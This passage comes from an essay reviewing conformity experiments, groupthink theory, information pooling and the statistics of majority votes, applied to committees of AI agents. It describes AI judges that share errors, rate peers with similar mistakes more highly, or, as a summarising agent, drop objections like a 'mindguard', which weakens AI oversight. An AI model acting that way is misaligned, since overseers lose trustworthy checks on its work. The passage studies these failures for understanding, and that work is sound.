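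Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, associate Sherif's experiments with private acceptance and Asch's with public compliance. This contrast is useful but a little too simple, since some of Asch's subjects came to believe that the majority was right. Deutsch and Gerard's students also followed the accomplices more often when they had to judge the lines from memory. Harder tasks give people more reason to rely on others, even if the others know no more than they do.

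This helps explain some confusing results about money. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's task with 210 people at the University of Bern and analysed results from 202 of them. Each subject faced five accomplices, who gave wrong answers on six of ten comparisons. Subjects who were not paid for accuracy went along with 33% of these wrong answers, close to Asch's figures. Others received one Swiss franc for every correct answer, on top of the 20 francs that everyone received for taking part, and their error rate was 25%. A small payment for accuracy therefore reduced conformity, but most of it remained. Franzen and Mader leave open whether a larger payment would have reduced it further.

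Baron, Vandello and Brunsman found in 1996 that paying people for accuracy could reduce or increase conformity. In their experiment, which Franzen and Mader summarise, 90 people answered questions about what they had witnessed, after hearing two accomplices give wrong answers. A chance to win $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity to 15% when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson paid 391 people online for correct answers to trivia questions and showed them the most popular answer to each. Payment made participants choose the popular answer more often.

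These results make sense if people treat others' answers as evidence. Someone who wants to be right has a reason to trust their own eyes when they can see the answer, and to look at what everyone else chose when they can't. The same would be true of an agent that cared only about the truth, so caring more about the truth would not always make it more independent.

Who receives the reward also matters. The theatre tickets that doubled errors in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment were a reward for whole groups. In another study that Franzen and Mader review, Fujita and Mori rewarded individuals in a version of Asch's task and found no conformity, although only ten people were in that condition.

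Franzen and Mader also asked their subjects five questions about Swiss politics, such as whether trade unions should have more power. When the accomplices all said yes to that question, 72% of the subjects said yes, compared with 29% when the accomplices all said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and note that it is close to the result for lines. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the 38% is the difference between subjects who heard a unanimous yes and subjects who heard a unanimous no. Without a group that answered alone, we can't tell how many people each majority swayed.

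### Other countries, other groups

In 1996, Rod Bond and Peter Smith published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering 133 experiments like Asch's from 17 countries. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that it was higher in collectivist cultures, which put more weight on the group than on the individual. Unlike Asch, they also found more conformity with larger majorities. Franzen and Mader give the average error rate in the 44 closest replications as 25%, so Asch's own results were somewhat high.

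These differences would be hard to explain by a fixed, inborn need for acceptance alone. People seem to learn how much to defer and to whom, and a language model could pick up the same habits from their writing.

Conformity also depends on who the majority are. Dominic Abrams and colleagues reported in 1990 that psychology students went along with wrong answers far more often when they thought the others were fellow psychology students than when they thought the others studied ancient history. The difference was largest when they answered aloud. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a similar 2019 result from Bosnia and Herzegovina, where students conformed more to a majority from their own group.

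Psychologists have no obvious advantage over historians in judging lines, so this looks like normative influence. The psychologist John Turner and his colleagues offered another explanation. People expect to see things the same way as people they consider similar to themselves, so disagreement with their own group makes them doubt their judgement, while disagreement with outsiders is easier to dismiss. On this account, group membership affects what people count as evidence, and the two kinds of influence are hard to distinguish.

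### Whether more intelligent people conform less

Asch expected to find differences between his three groups of students. One group of 70 came from a small private college and were considerably more intelligent than the average student. They had been to excellent schools, where teachers encouraged them to stand up for their convictions. Another 25 came from a large city college, and 28 came from a state teachers' college, whose students had received a weaker education. The three groups' error rates were 33.4%, 43.0% and 39.3% respectively, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

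This puzzled Asch. One possibility he raised was that the students from the private college really were more independent but faced a harder test, because each subject's majority came from his own college. A clever student might find it harder to dismiss other clever students, and in this group the accomplices were often his friends. If so, greater ability made the individual more independent but also made the majority more convincing, as on the committee of equally capable agents described earlier.

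The best-known evidence that intelligence does protect people comes from Richard Crutchfield's *Conformity and Character* (1955). Crutchfield did without accomplices. His subjects sat in separate booths and answered by pressing switches, while lights on a panel seemed to show what the others had chosen. In fact Crutchfield controlled the lights. Among 50 men, those whom his staff rated as more intellectually competent conformed much less, with a correlation of around −0.6. (A correlation of −1 would mean that conformity fell in exact step with competence, and 0 that the two had no such relation.)

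That is a strong relationship, but staff rated each man's intellectual competence by watching and talking to him, so the ratings may partly reflect how confident he seemed. The men who conformed less also scored higher for leadership, self-assertiveness and self-respect. It's quite possible that confidence made them resist the group and also made them look clever.

Other researchers have used school results, which at least don't depend on an experimenter's impression. Franzen and Mader report that in 1964 Iscoe, Williams and Harvey had pupils aged 7 to 15 count the ticks of a metronome, and found no correlation between school records and conformity. Uchida and colleagues, however, found that high achievers aged 12 to 14 conformed less than low achievers.

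Franzen and Mader gave their subjects an intelligence test of six puzzles, in which they picked the symbol that completed a pattern. Scores had no significant relation to conformity in the sample as a whole. Among men, each additional puzzle solved was associated with 0.27 fewer conforming answers out of six. This could easily be chance, because the difference between men and women was not significant either.

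Their null result doesn't rule out a modest effect. They measured intelligence with only six puzzles and conformity with only six critical trials, so both measures are rough. If half of the variation in the puzzle scores and 70% of the variation in the conformity scores reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of −0.25 would appear as about −0.15. A study of 202 people would detect a correlation of that size only a little more than half the time. The subjects were also students, who probably differ less in intelligence than the general population, which would make a relationship even harder to find.

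The same study gives little support to the argument that AI agents would conform less because they lack social needs. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about wanting approval did not conform significantly more overall, although there was a small relationship among women. Of the traits Franzen and Mader measured, only openness to experience was clearly associated with less conformity.

Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, in *The When and Who of Social Learning and Conformist Transmission* (2016), distinguished using other people's answers at all from favouring the majority out of proportion to its size. Asch's task does not separate the two. If 60% of a group choose a certain line, someone who copies a random member will choose it 60% of the time, whereas someone with a conformist bias will choose it more often.

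People with higher scores on an intelligence test relied less on others' answers overall. But conformist bias was stronger among low and high scorers than among those in the middle. Perhaps the most able people ask for help less often and, when they need it, recognise that a clear majority is usually the best guide. If so, greater intelligence could make someone rely on others less often but more willing to follow a clear majority when they need help.

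Together, these studies make it plausible that more intelligent people conform somewhat less, at least in some settings, but they don't show that the effect is large. The strongest correlation was found using the least reliable measure of intelligence, and the studies that used grades or tests had conflicting results.

### Beyond the human range

Even a reliable correlation among people would be a poor basis for predicting what a far more capable mind would do. Suppose that each additional 15 points of IQ went with one fewer error on Asch's 12 critical trials, starting from the average of 4.4. A straight line would reach zero errors at 66 points above the average, where there are almost no people to test. Data from the middle of the range can't show whether the real relationship would follow that line, flatten out at two errors, or turn upwards again, as conformist bias did among Muthukrishna's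 high scorers.

The correlation between intelligence and resistance to conformity may be mostly due to confidence. Intelligent people have usually done well at school and spent years hearing that they were right, which may make them more willing to disagree with a group. An artificial agent's confidence might not match its ability, depending on how developers trained it.

Asch's experiments are also a problem for the argument that better reasoning protects against conformity. His subjects were already able to do the task, since people who judged the lines without group pressure were right more than 99% of the time. Many still gave way, and they differed from those who resisted in how they handled the disagreement. Being better at judging lines could hardly have made their first impressions more accurate. It might have given them more reason to trust those impressions, but several subjects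 were certain of what they saw and still answered with the group.

The experiments on people suggest that the intelligence of able people is not enough by itself to prevent conformity. Asch's best-educated group still gave wrong answers on a third of the critical trials. Crutchfield's results and the better school study, if given weight, are also some evidence that conformity tends to fall as ability rises. But the people in these experiments all had human upbringings and cared to some degree about their reputations. An AI agent that differed from them in those respects as well as in ability might conform more or less than this trend suggests.

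## Janis's theory of groupthink and the evidence for it

Irving Janis studied presidents and their advisers deciding whether to go to war, whereas Asch and most of those who followed him studied students who had very little at stake. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, Janis first thought of groupthink in a seminar at Yale about small-group psychology. He outlined the theory in 1971, published a book about it in 1972 and revised the book in 1982.

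Janis built the theory from four decisions that ended badly: the failure to prepare Pearl Harbor for a Japanese attack in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and the escalation of the Vietnam War between 1964 and 1967. He compared these with two that ended well, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research (Esser, 1998), notes that Janis later added the Nixon White House's cover-up of the Watergate burglary, which he considered his best example.

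### From cohesion to a bad decision

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lays out Janis's theory as a causal chain that starts with an at least moderately cohesive group. Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient.

Groupthink becomes more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a preferred option, has no methodical way of making decisions, or consists of people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also makes it more likely. Members may face a serious threat and see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's, or they may have lost confidence because of recent failures, a very difficult task or a moral dilemma.

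According to the theory, these conditions strengthen the drive for agreement that defines groupthink. Janis listed eight symptoms:

1. Members feel invulnerable and take extreme risks. When Admiral Kimmel, the commander at Pearl Harbor, learned that his intelligence chief had lost radio contact with the Japanese aircraft carriers, he joked about it.
2. They explain away warnings. Some of President Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if it didn't, the answer was that another four weeks would do it.
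3. They take it for granted that their group is moral.
4. They see their opponents as too evil to negotiate with, or too weak or stupid to resist.
5. They put pressure on anyone who expresses doubts. Johnson greeted one doubter with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."
6. They keep their own doubts to themselves.
7. They think everyone agrees, partly because they treat silence as consent.
8. Some of them become "mindguards", who shield the leader and the other members from unwelcome information.

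The group then handles the decision badly. It considers only a few alternatives and doesn't think through its objectives. It doesn't reconsider its first choice when new risks emerge, or revisit options it has rejected. It gathers little information, pays most attention to whatever supports its plan, and doesn't prepare for the plan to fail. Janis expected most such decisions to fail, though some might succeed by luck.

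### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 a brigade of Cuban exiles, organised by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to help overthrow Fidel Castro. President Kennedy and his advisers had accepted the plan's assumptions that old B-26 bombers would destroy Castro's air force before the landing, that his army would be too weak to stop a small brigade from holding a beachhead, and that he would be unable to put down uprisings in support of the exiles. All three assumptions were wrong, and the invasion failed within days.

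The advisers included Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, and the historian Arthur Schlesinger. Janis considered the group one of the greatest collections of intellectual talent in the history of American government, and he concluded that stupidity was certainly not the explanation.

Several people did object. Schlesinger wrote a memorandum against the plan, but at the meetings he only asked a few timid questions. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told Schlesinger at a birthday party not to push his objections any further, since the president had made up his mind. Three officials outside the group also had strong objections, which Rusk did not pass on. The president asked sceptical questions but let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately. At the most important meeting, he asked the members for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger.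 Even the president, Rusk and McNamara turned out to have had very different assumptions about the plan.

People often cite the Bay of Pigs as evidence that intelligence doesn't protect a group from groupthink. The advisers were capable of questioning the three assumptions, but they couldn't consider objections that never reached them. The missile crisis strengthens the case, because essentially the same people handled it well eighteen months later, after Kennedy had changed how they worked. Their intelligence presumably hadn't changed much, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement.

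The Bay of Pigs shows at most that intelligence is not enough to prevent a bad group decision, since nobody knows what a less able group would have done with the same plan. Janis also conceded that much of the failure came from faulty information, so it was partly a shared error.

The missile crisis is also an imperfect comparison. Esser describes a 1989 reanalysis in which McCauley divided the crisis into two decisions. The group first decided quickly on a tough military response, and McCauley classed this decision as groupthink. The group then carefully considered what form the response should take and chose a naval blockade.

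### Groupthink in the laboratory

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink since Janis's book. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

In one of the first experiments, which Aldag and Fuller describe, Flowers gave teams of undergraduates a school staffing problem. Some teams were made up of people who knew each other and others of strangers. Flowers had trained some leaders to press for their own solution and the rest to encourage discussion. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members knew each other made no difference.

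Other experiments gave little support to the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. Leana found in 1985 that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. This contradicts the theory's prediction, although Janis himself had expected people who felt accepted to be less afraid to speak. In 1994 Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Esser notes weak evidence in their data of a harmful effect in large groups whose cohesion came from members liking each other.

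Some results fit the theory better. Courtright found that among groups told to cooperate and given little time, cohesive groups disagreed less than others. Turner and colleagues made some groups cohesive by having members discuss their similarities and wear group labels, and threatened some groups by warning them that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Groups that were both cohesive and threatened made poor decisions, but so did groups that were neither. Cohesive groups under threat made better decisions when they had an excuse for failing. This fits Janis's idea that members are trying to protect their self-esteem.

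The evidence about leaders is more consistent. Esser lists four experiments in which directive or power-seeking leaders narrowed the discussion, and a fifth with mixed results. But Aldag and Fuller point out that the link is true almost by definition, since a group will consider fewer options if its leader promotes one and discourages discussion of others. It matters more whether the group then decides badly, and Turner and Pratkanis report that few experiments have produced the poor decisions that the theory predicts.

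A defender of Janis can reasonably argue that the experiments were too artificial to count against his theory. Students solving an invented staffing problem do not share responsibility for a war, and telling strangers that they will get along does not make them a close team. If so, any results from these experiments that favor the theory should be discounted too.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

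The remaining evidence comes from historical cases, most of which researchers chose because they had ended badly. Aldag and Fuller argue that studying only fiascoes can't show what causes them. Suppose 80% of committees overestimate how much their members agree, but this has no effect on their decisions. About 80% of the committees behind disasters will then have overestimated it too, and anyone who studies only disasters may mistake this for a cause. People who know that a decision turned out badly also tend to infer that the group made it badly.

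McCauley's reanalysis included two decisions without groupthink. He looked for eight of the conditions that might lead to groupthink. All the groups were cohesive and faced an outside threat, so neither condition could explain why only some of them showed groupthink. The other six conditions were present in 21 of 36 possible instances (58%) across the six groupthink decisions, and in 5 of 12 (42%) across the two others. Without Watergate, where he found all six, the groupthink figure drops to 50%. With so few decisions, the difference between those with groupthink and those without means very little.

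Esser considers a 1992 study by Tetlock and colleagues the most rigorous of the case studies. They took historians' accounts of ten decisions, described each group using a standard set of statements, and compared the results with an ideal pattern of groupthink. They agreed with Janis about which of his seven original cases involved groupthink. They also found that a group's drive for agreement was strongly linked to faults in its structure and procedures, but only weakly linked to cohesion and stress. But the historians knew how each decision had turned out, which may have influenced their descriptions of the groups.

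Janis, Herek and Huth studied 19 international crises, not only fiascoes, and found that decisions with more procedural defects had worse results for the United States. This supports the last step in Janis's theory, that bad procedure leads to bad outcomes, but it doesn't show that cohesion causes bad procedure.

Later research also casts doubt on Janis's reading of the Bay of Pigs. McCauley concluded that the decision involved public compliance, whereas Janis had emphasised sincere agreement. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) suggests that a "runaway norm" contributed to both the Bay of Pigs and Watergate.

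Declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs have since suggested a more political explanation. Kennedy seems to have judged his options largely by their political consequences and to have wanted to avoid a loss that would damage his reputation. If so, a group of strangers advising him might well have approved the invasion too. Turner and Pratkanis mention Kramer's related proposal that a desire to keep political power can itself produce groupthink in governments.

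Reviewers disagree about what to do with the theory. Esser thought it was too early to judge and valued it mainly for the ideas it had inspired. Fuller and Aldag wanted to abandon it. In *Groupthink* (2022), Aldag still complains that textbooks, teachers and the press present the theory as established fact.

### What only one member knows

There is better evidence for a simpler problem, which is that groups tend to discuss what all their members already know and neglect what only one of them knows. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) showed how this can lead a group to the wrong choice even if nobody is under pressure to agree.

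Their subjects were students who met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four of each, and the rest of the information about all three was neutral. Of the groups in which every member read all the information, 83% chose A.

In other groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. In some of these groups, each student also read all of B's good points and only one of its bad ones. In the rest, two students got information that favoured B and the other two got information that favoured C. The four students in each group still had all the information between them, and the instructions warned them that the others might know things they didn't.

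Only 18% of the groups with divided information chose A, although random guessing would have been right a third of the time. Where everyone's information favored B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after. Groups split between B and C chose A no more often, although Stasser and Titus had expected them to exchange more information and discover A's merits. Every group with divided information that chose A had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

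A smaller example, adapted from one of theirs, shows how reasonable people can end up in this position. Three people have to hire either Alice or Bob. There are seven good reasons to hire Alice and four to hire Bob, all equally important. Everyone knows all four reasons to hire Bob and the same one reason to hire Alice. Each person also knows two reasons to hire Alice that the others don't, learned from separate phone calls to her former colleagues.

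Each member therefore knows four reasons for Bob and three for Alice, and sensibly prefers Bob. At the meeting they explain their preferences by listing Bob's strengths, which they all already know, and they hire him. Nobody lies or hides anything out of fear. If each of them had mentioned one thing from their phone calls, everyone would have known five reasons for Alice and four for Bob.

Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. People argue for what they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each member of a three-person group has a one-in-three chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to only one of them has a 33% chance of coming up. A fact known to all three has a 70% chance, because it is left out only if all three fail to mention it.

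In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid subjects for choosing the best candidate and gave each characteristic a numerical rating so that people would agree about what counted as good. The groups still chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod also found that groups decided better when they brought up more of the information that only one member had.

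Cohesion may even help here. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, describes a murder-mystery task in which groups of strangers did best at identifying the culprit when everyone had the same clues. When important clues were divided among the members, groups that included people who knew each other did better. Perhaps people find it easier to bring up an odd fact among friends.

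### Which parts need human motives

Janis explained groupthink mainly by human motives. He thought members supported one another to protect their self-esteem and stay calm, especially when they shared responsibility for a grave decision. Believing in their own morality spared them guilt, and an illusion of invulnerability made risks less frightening. An artificial agent without fear, guilt or loyalty would not have these reasons to deceive itself, though it might still imitate people who deceive themselves.

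Other parts of the theory depend only on how a group is set up. Artificial agents could work without an outside check or a methodical procedure, and if they were all copies of one model, they would be more alike than the members of any cabinet. They could also mistake silence for agreement. An agent that summarised reports for the others would have the same effect as a mindguard if it left out an objection to save space.

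AI agents could neglect unshared information too. Stasser and Titus took away the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so their subjects had to rely on memory. Agents that still had the full text would not have to, and could send each other everything they had. But if they exchanged only short messages explaining their preferences, they could make the same mistake as the committee that hired Bob.

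The evidence is stronger for these structural parts than for cohesion and stress, the conditions most closely tied to human feelings. Much of the better-supported part of the theory would therefore hold without those feelings.

In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders accepted the leader's solution, but their members agreed with it less in private. Some members probably went along because they didn't want to oppose the leader. An AI agent without that reluctance would follow a leader only if it was instructed to or took the leader's opinion as evidence.

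## How much weight a majority's opinion deserves

An agent that doesn't care about pleasing anyone can still learn from what others think. How much it should learn is a question of probability and depends heavily on how the others reached their opinion, not just on how many of them hold it.

### Seven colleagues against one

Suppose an agent reviewing the bridge has checked the steel plate and found it too thin. It puts the odds that the plate is faulty at 19 to 1, a 95% chance. It then learns that seven colleagues consider the plate sound. Each of them is right 80% of the time, whether a plate is sound or faulty.

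Such a colleague calls a sound plate sound 80% of the time and a faulty plate sound 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, one verdict of "sound" favors the plate being sound by 4 to 1. If the seven colleagues worked separately and their mistakes are unrelated, their verdicts together favor it by 4 to the power of 7, or 16,384 to 1. The agent's own odds were 19 to 1 that the plate is faulty, so it should now put the odds at about 862 to 1 that the plate is sound, and change its answer.

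But if six of the seven copied the other one, all seven verdicts rest on a single check and together carry odds of only 4 to 1. The agent should then still think the plate is faulty, at odds of almost 5 to 1.

In practice the agent probably won't know which of these happened. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the seven worked independently and a 10% chance that six of them copied the other. It should still keep its answer. Seven independent colleagues would all be wrong about once in 78,000 cases, but if six copied, all seven would be wrong one time in five. Almost all of the risk that the seven are wrong together therefore comes from the small chance of copying, and their agreement favors their answer by only about 13 to 1. The agent should change its answer only if it puts the chance of copying below about 6.5%.

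More agreement can even weaken the case for the majority's view. If fourteen colleagues all call the plate sound, and the chance that all but one copied is again 10%, their agreement gives odds of only about 6 to 1 that it is sound. Fourteen independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time would rarely all agree, so unanimity is a sign of copying.

Any highly capable agent could easily do this arithmetic. Finding out whether the colleagues copied is harder, because it takes information about them, such as a record of who ran which calculation and when. An agent can't get that just by reasoning better.

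### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting majorities comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose that voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of seven is right 71% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

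Voters are independent here if, once the correct answer is fixed, knowing that one voter got it wrong doesn't help you predict whether another did. Good voters can be independent and still agree often, because they are often right.

Independent voters also disagree more than people might expect. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel would be divided, with at least two votes on each side. For twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel is divided about 61% of the time. If a real panel is divided much less often, its members may be making the same errors, although easy questions would also reduce disagreement.

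The margin of a vote matters as well. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of fourteen independent advisers, each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. An eight-to-six majority is as reliable as two advisers who agree on their own, because the other twelve votes cancel out.

### How many votes a group is worth

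When voters share some of their errors, a simple formula estimates how many independent voters they are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one voter's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if all the voters always make mistakes on the same questions. A hundred voters with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 3.3 independent ones. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent voters can never exceed 1/r.

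To derive the formula, let v be the variance of each judgement's error, which measures how widely the errors spread. The average of n judgements has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent judgements has one of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits this result to Clemen and Winkler, who derived it for judgements with normally distributed errors. The result is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes, but it can be applied to the seven colleagues. Each effective vote multiplies the odds by 4, so the colleagues together need to be worth just over two effective votes to outweigh the agent's odds of 19 to 1. They are worth less than that if the correlation between their errors is above roughly 0.38.

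### Measuring shared errors in language models

AI models can make the same mistakes for many reasons. Copies of one model share all their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Models from different companies have different weights, but may have learned from much of the same text and been trained in similar ways. Several research teams have measured how much models' errors overlap, mostly by giving models the same questions separately.

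Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters.

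All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous questions. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Hard questions, which everybody tends to fail, explain little of the correlation between the models' errors, at least when difficulty is measured by how much people disagreed. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent voters.

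People did better, with groups of human annotators worth 4.0 to 5.8 voters on three sets of questions. But Kohli estimated these figures by drawing ten labels at a time from the pooled human answers, and the same people's answers also determined what counted as correct, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Other panels gave similar results:

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
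|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 10 judges built from 5 small open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. They made ten judges from five open-weight models by giving each model two different prompts. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check product labels for online shopping. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 between different families. Using different families therefore helped, but the errors were still far from independent.

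Models from different companies do not necessarily make independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors consisted of models from different companies.

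A committee of models that make the same mistakes could unanimously approve a faulty bridge even if none of them conformed to the others. Discussion could still make things worse, because each model would see the others repeat its mistake and might take this as independent confirmation.

Panels can still be useful when their members share errors. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its judges. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), on every benchmark that still left room for improvement, agreement among different models was the best way to choose between twelve candidate answers without knowing the correct one. The paper attributes this to the models making different errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) also cites an earlier study in which the median forecast of twelve models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. That study had only 31 questions, though, so it could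 easily have missed a real difference.

### Whether more accurate models err more alike

Measurements so far mostly suggest that agents' errors become less independent as the agents become more capable. If errors instead became more independent, committees of highly capable agents would be safer, because their members would make fewer mistakes and more often catch each other's.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure of agreement that adjusts for accuracy, since accurate models often agree simply because they are both right. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree on 82% of questions by chance. The measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two models actually agreed on 91% of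 questions, they would score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models' mistakes were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The similar trend that Kim and colleagues found also remained after they accounted for shared developers and architectures.

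Hossain and colleagues' results extend this to much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the three would have been right about 98% of the time. The majority was actually right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single model.

Part of this pattern may come from faulty answer keys, which can make two correct models appear to share an error. Suppose two models each score 92%, half of their recorded errors are faults in the key, and their genuine mistakes are unrelated. The correlation between their recorded errors would still be almost 0.5. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found faulty keys in several well-known tests, including MMLU-Pro, one of the two that Goel and colleagues used.

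When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of their labels at random, the correlation among the ten open-weight judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so bad labels would account for few of their errors. The test is weaker evidence about models that are rarely wrong. Many researchers have found a trend towards more similar errors, so it is probably real, but its size among the best models is uncertain.

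It is also unclear why models make correlated errors. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further on people's preferences, the models' errors became slightly less correlated, so this kind of training alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Extra reasoning doesn't clearly help. When Kohli asked the nine models to reason step by step, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the majority's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

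Adding weaker models can make a panel's votes much more independent but its majority only a little more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to a panel of six leading models, which doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached on their own.

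### Whether agents can judge independence

Shao and colleagues tested whether recent models can allow for dependence between reports when told about it. Each model was given six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The instructions gave the correlation between reports from the same source. Three matching reports from one source were worth three independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.7 at 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and one at 1, where the reports were copies.

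A blanket rule against trusting agreement would be a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities when the reports were independent. When then told to count each source only once, both models did so in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse because they discarded good evidence. The same instruction improved the answers of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, when the reports were copies but worsened them when the reports were independent.

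This suggests that the strongest models can already do the necessary reasoning, at least on a simple problem. But they were told how the reports were related, whereas an agent on a committee would usually have to work this out from messages that might not say who had read what.

Agents may also misjudge how reliable their peers are. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The nine models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. An agent that decided whom to trust this way would give the most weight to peers that make similar mistakes, and those peers are the least able to correct it.

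According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt another system's error more readily if they already found that wrong answer plausible. Peers with similar training are likely to make such errors. The paper also found that a message's source label alone changed how much weight models gave it, so a message falsely labeled as an independent check might carry as much weight as a real one.

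### Agreeing to disagree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out disagreement between ideal reasoners. Suppose two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they receive any evidence, then receive different private evidence and update correctly by Bayes' rule. If their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

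The proof starts by combining everything that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob into a single fact, F. Alice's probability is the same in every situation compatible with F, because otherwise her probability wouldn't be common knowledge. Someone who knew only F would therefore give that probability too, since theirs would be an average of Alice's identical probabilities across those situations. The same argument applies to Bob. Since Alice and Bob started with the same prior, only one probability is correct given F, so theirs must match.

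The assumptions are very strong. Real people have different priors, make mistakes when they update their beliefs, and don't know for certain that others are honest and rational. Copies of one AI model might come closer to sharing a prior, but they would also share any false beliefs it contains.

Even when all the assumptions hold, two people can agree without pooling what they know. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin land, Bob sees another, and they want to know whether the coins match. Whatever each of them sees, each says 50%. Repeating their probabilities would never change anything, but they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw. A committee whose members share only their conclusions can have the same problem.

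### When equals disagree

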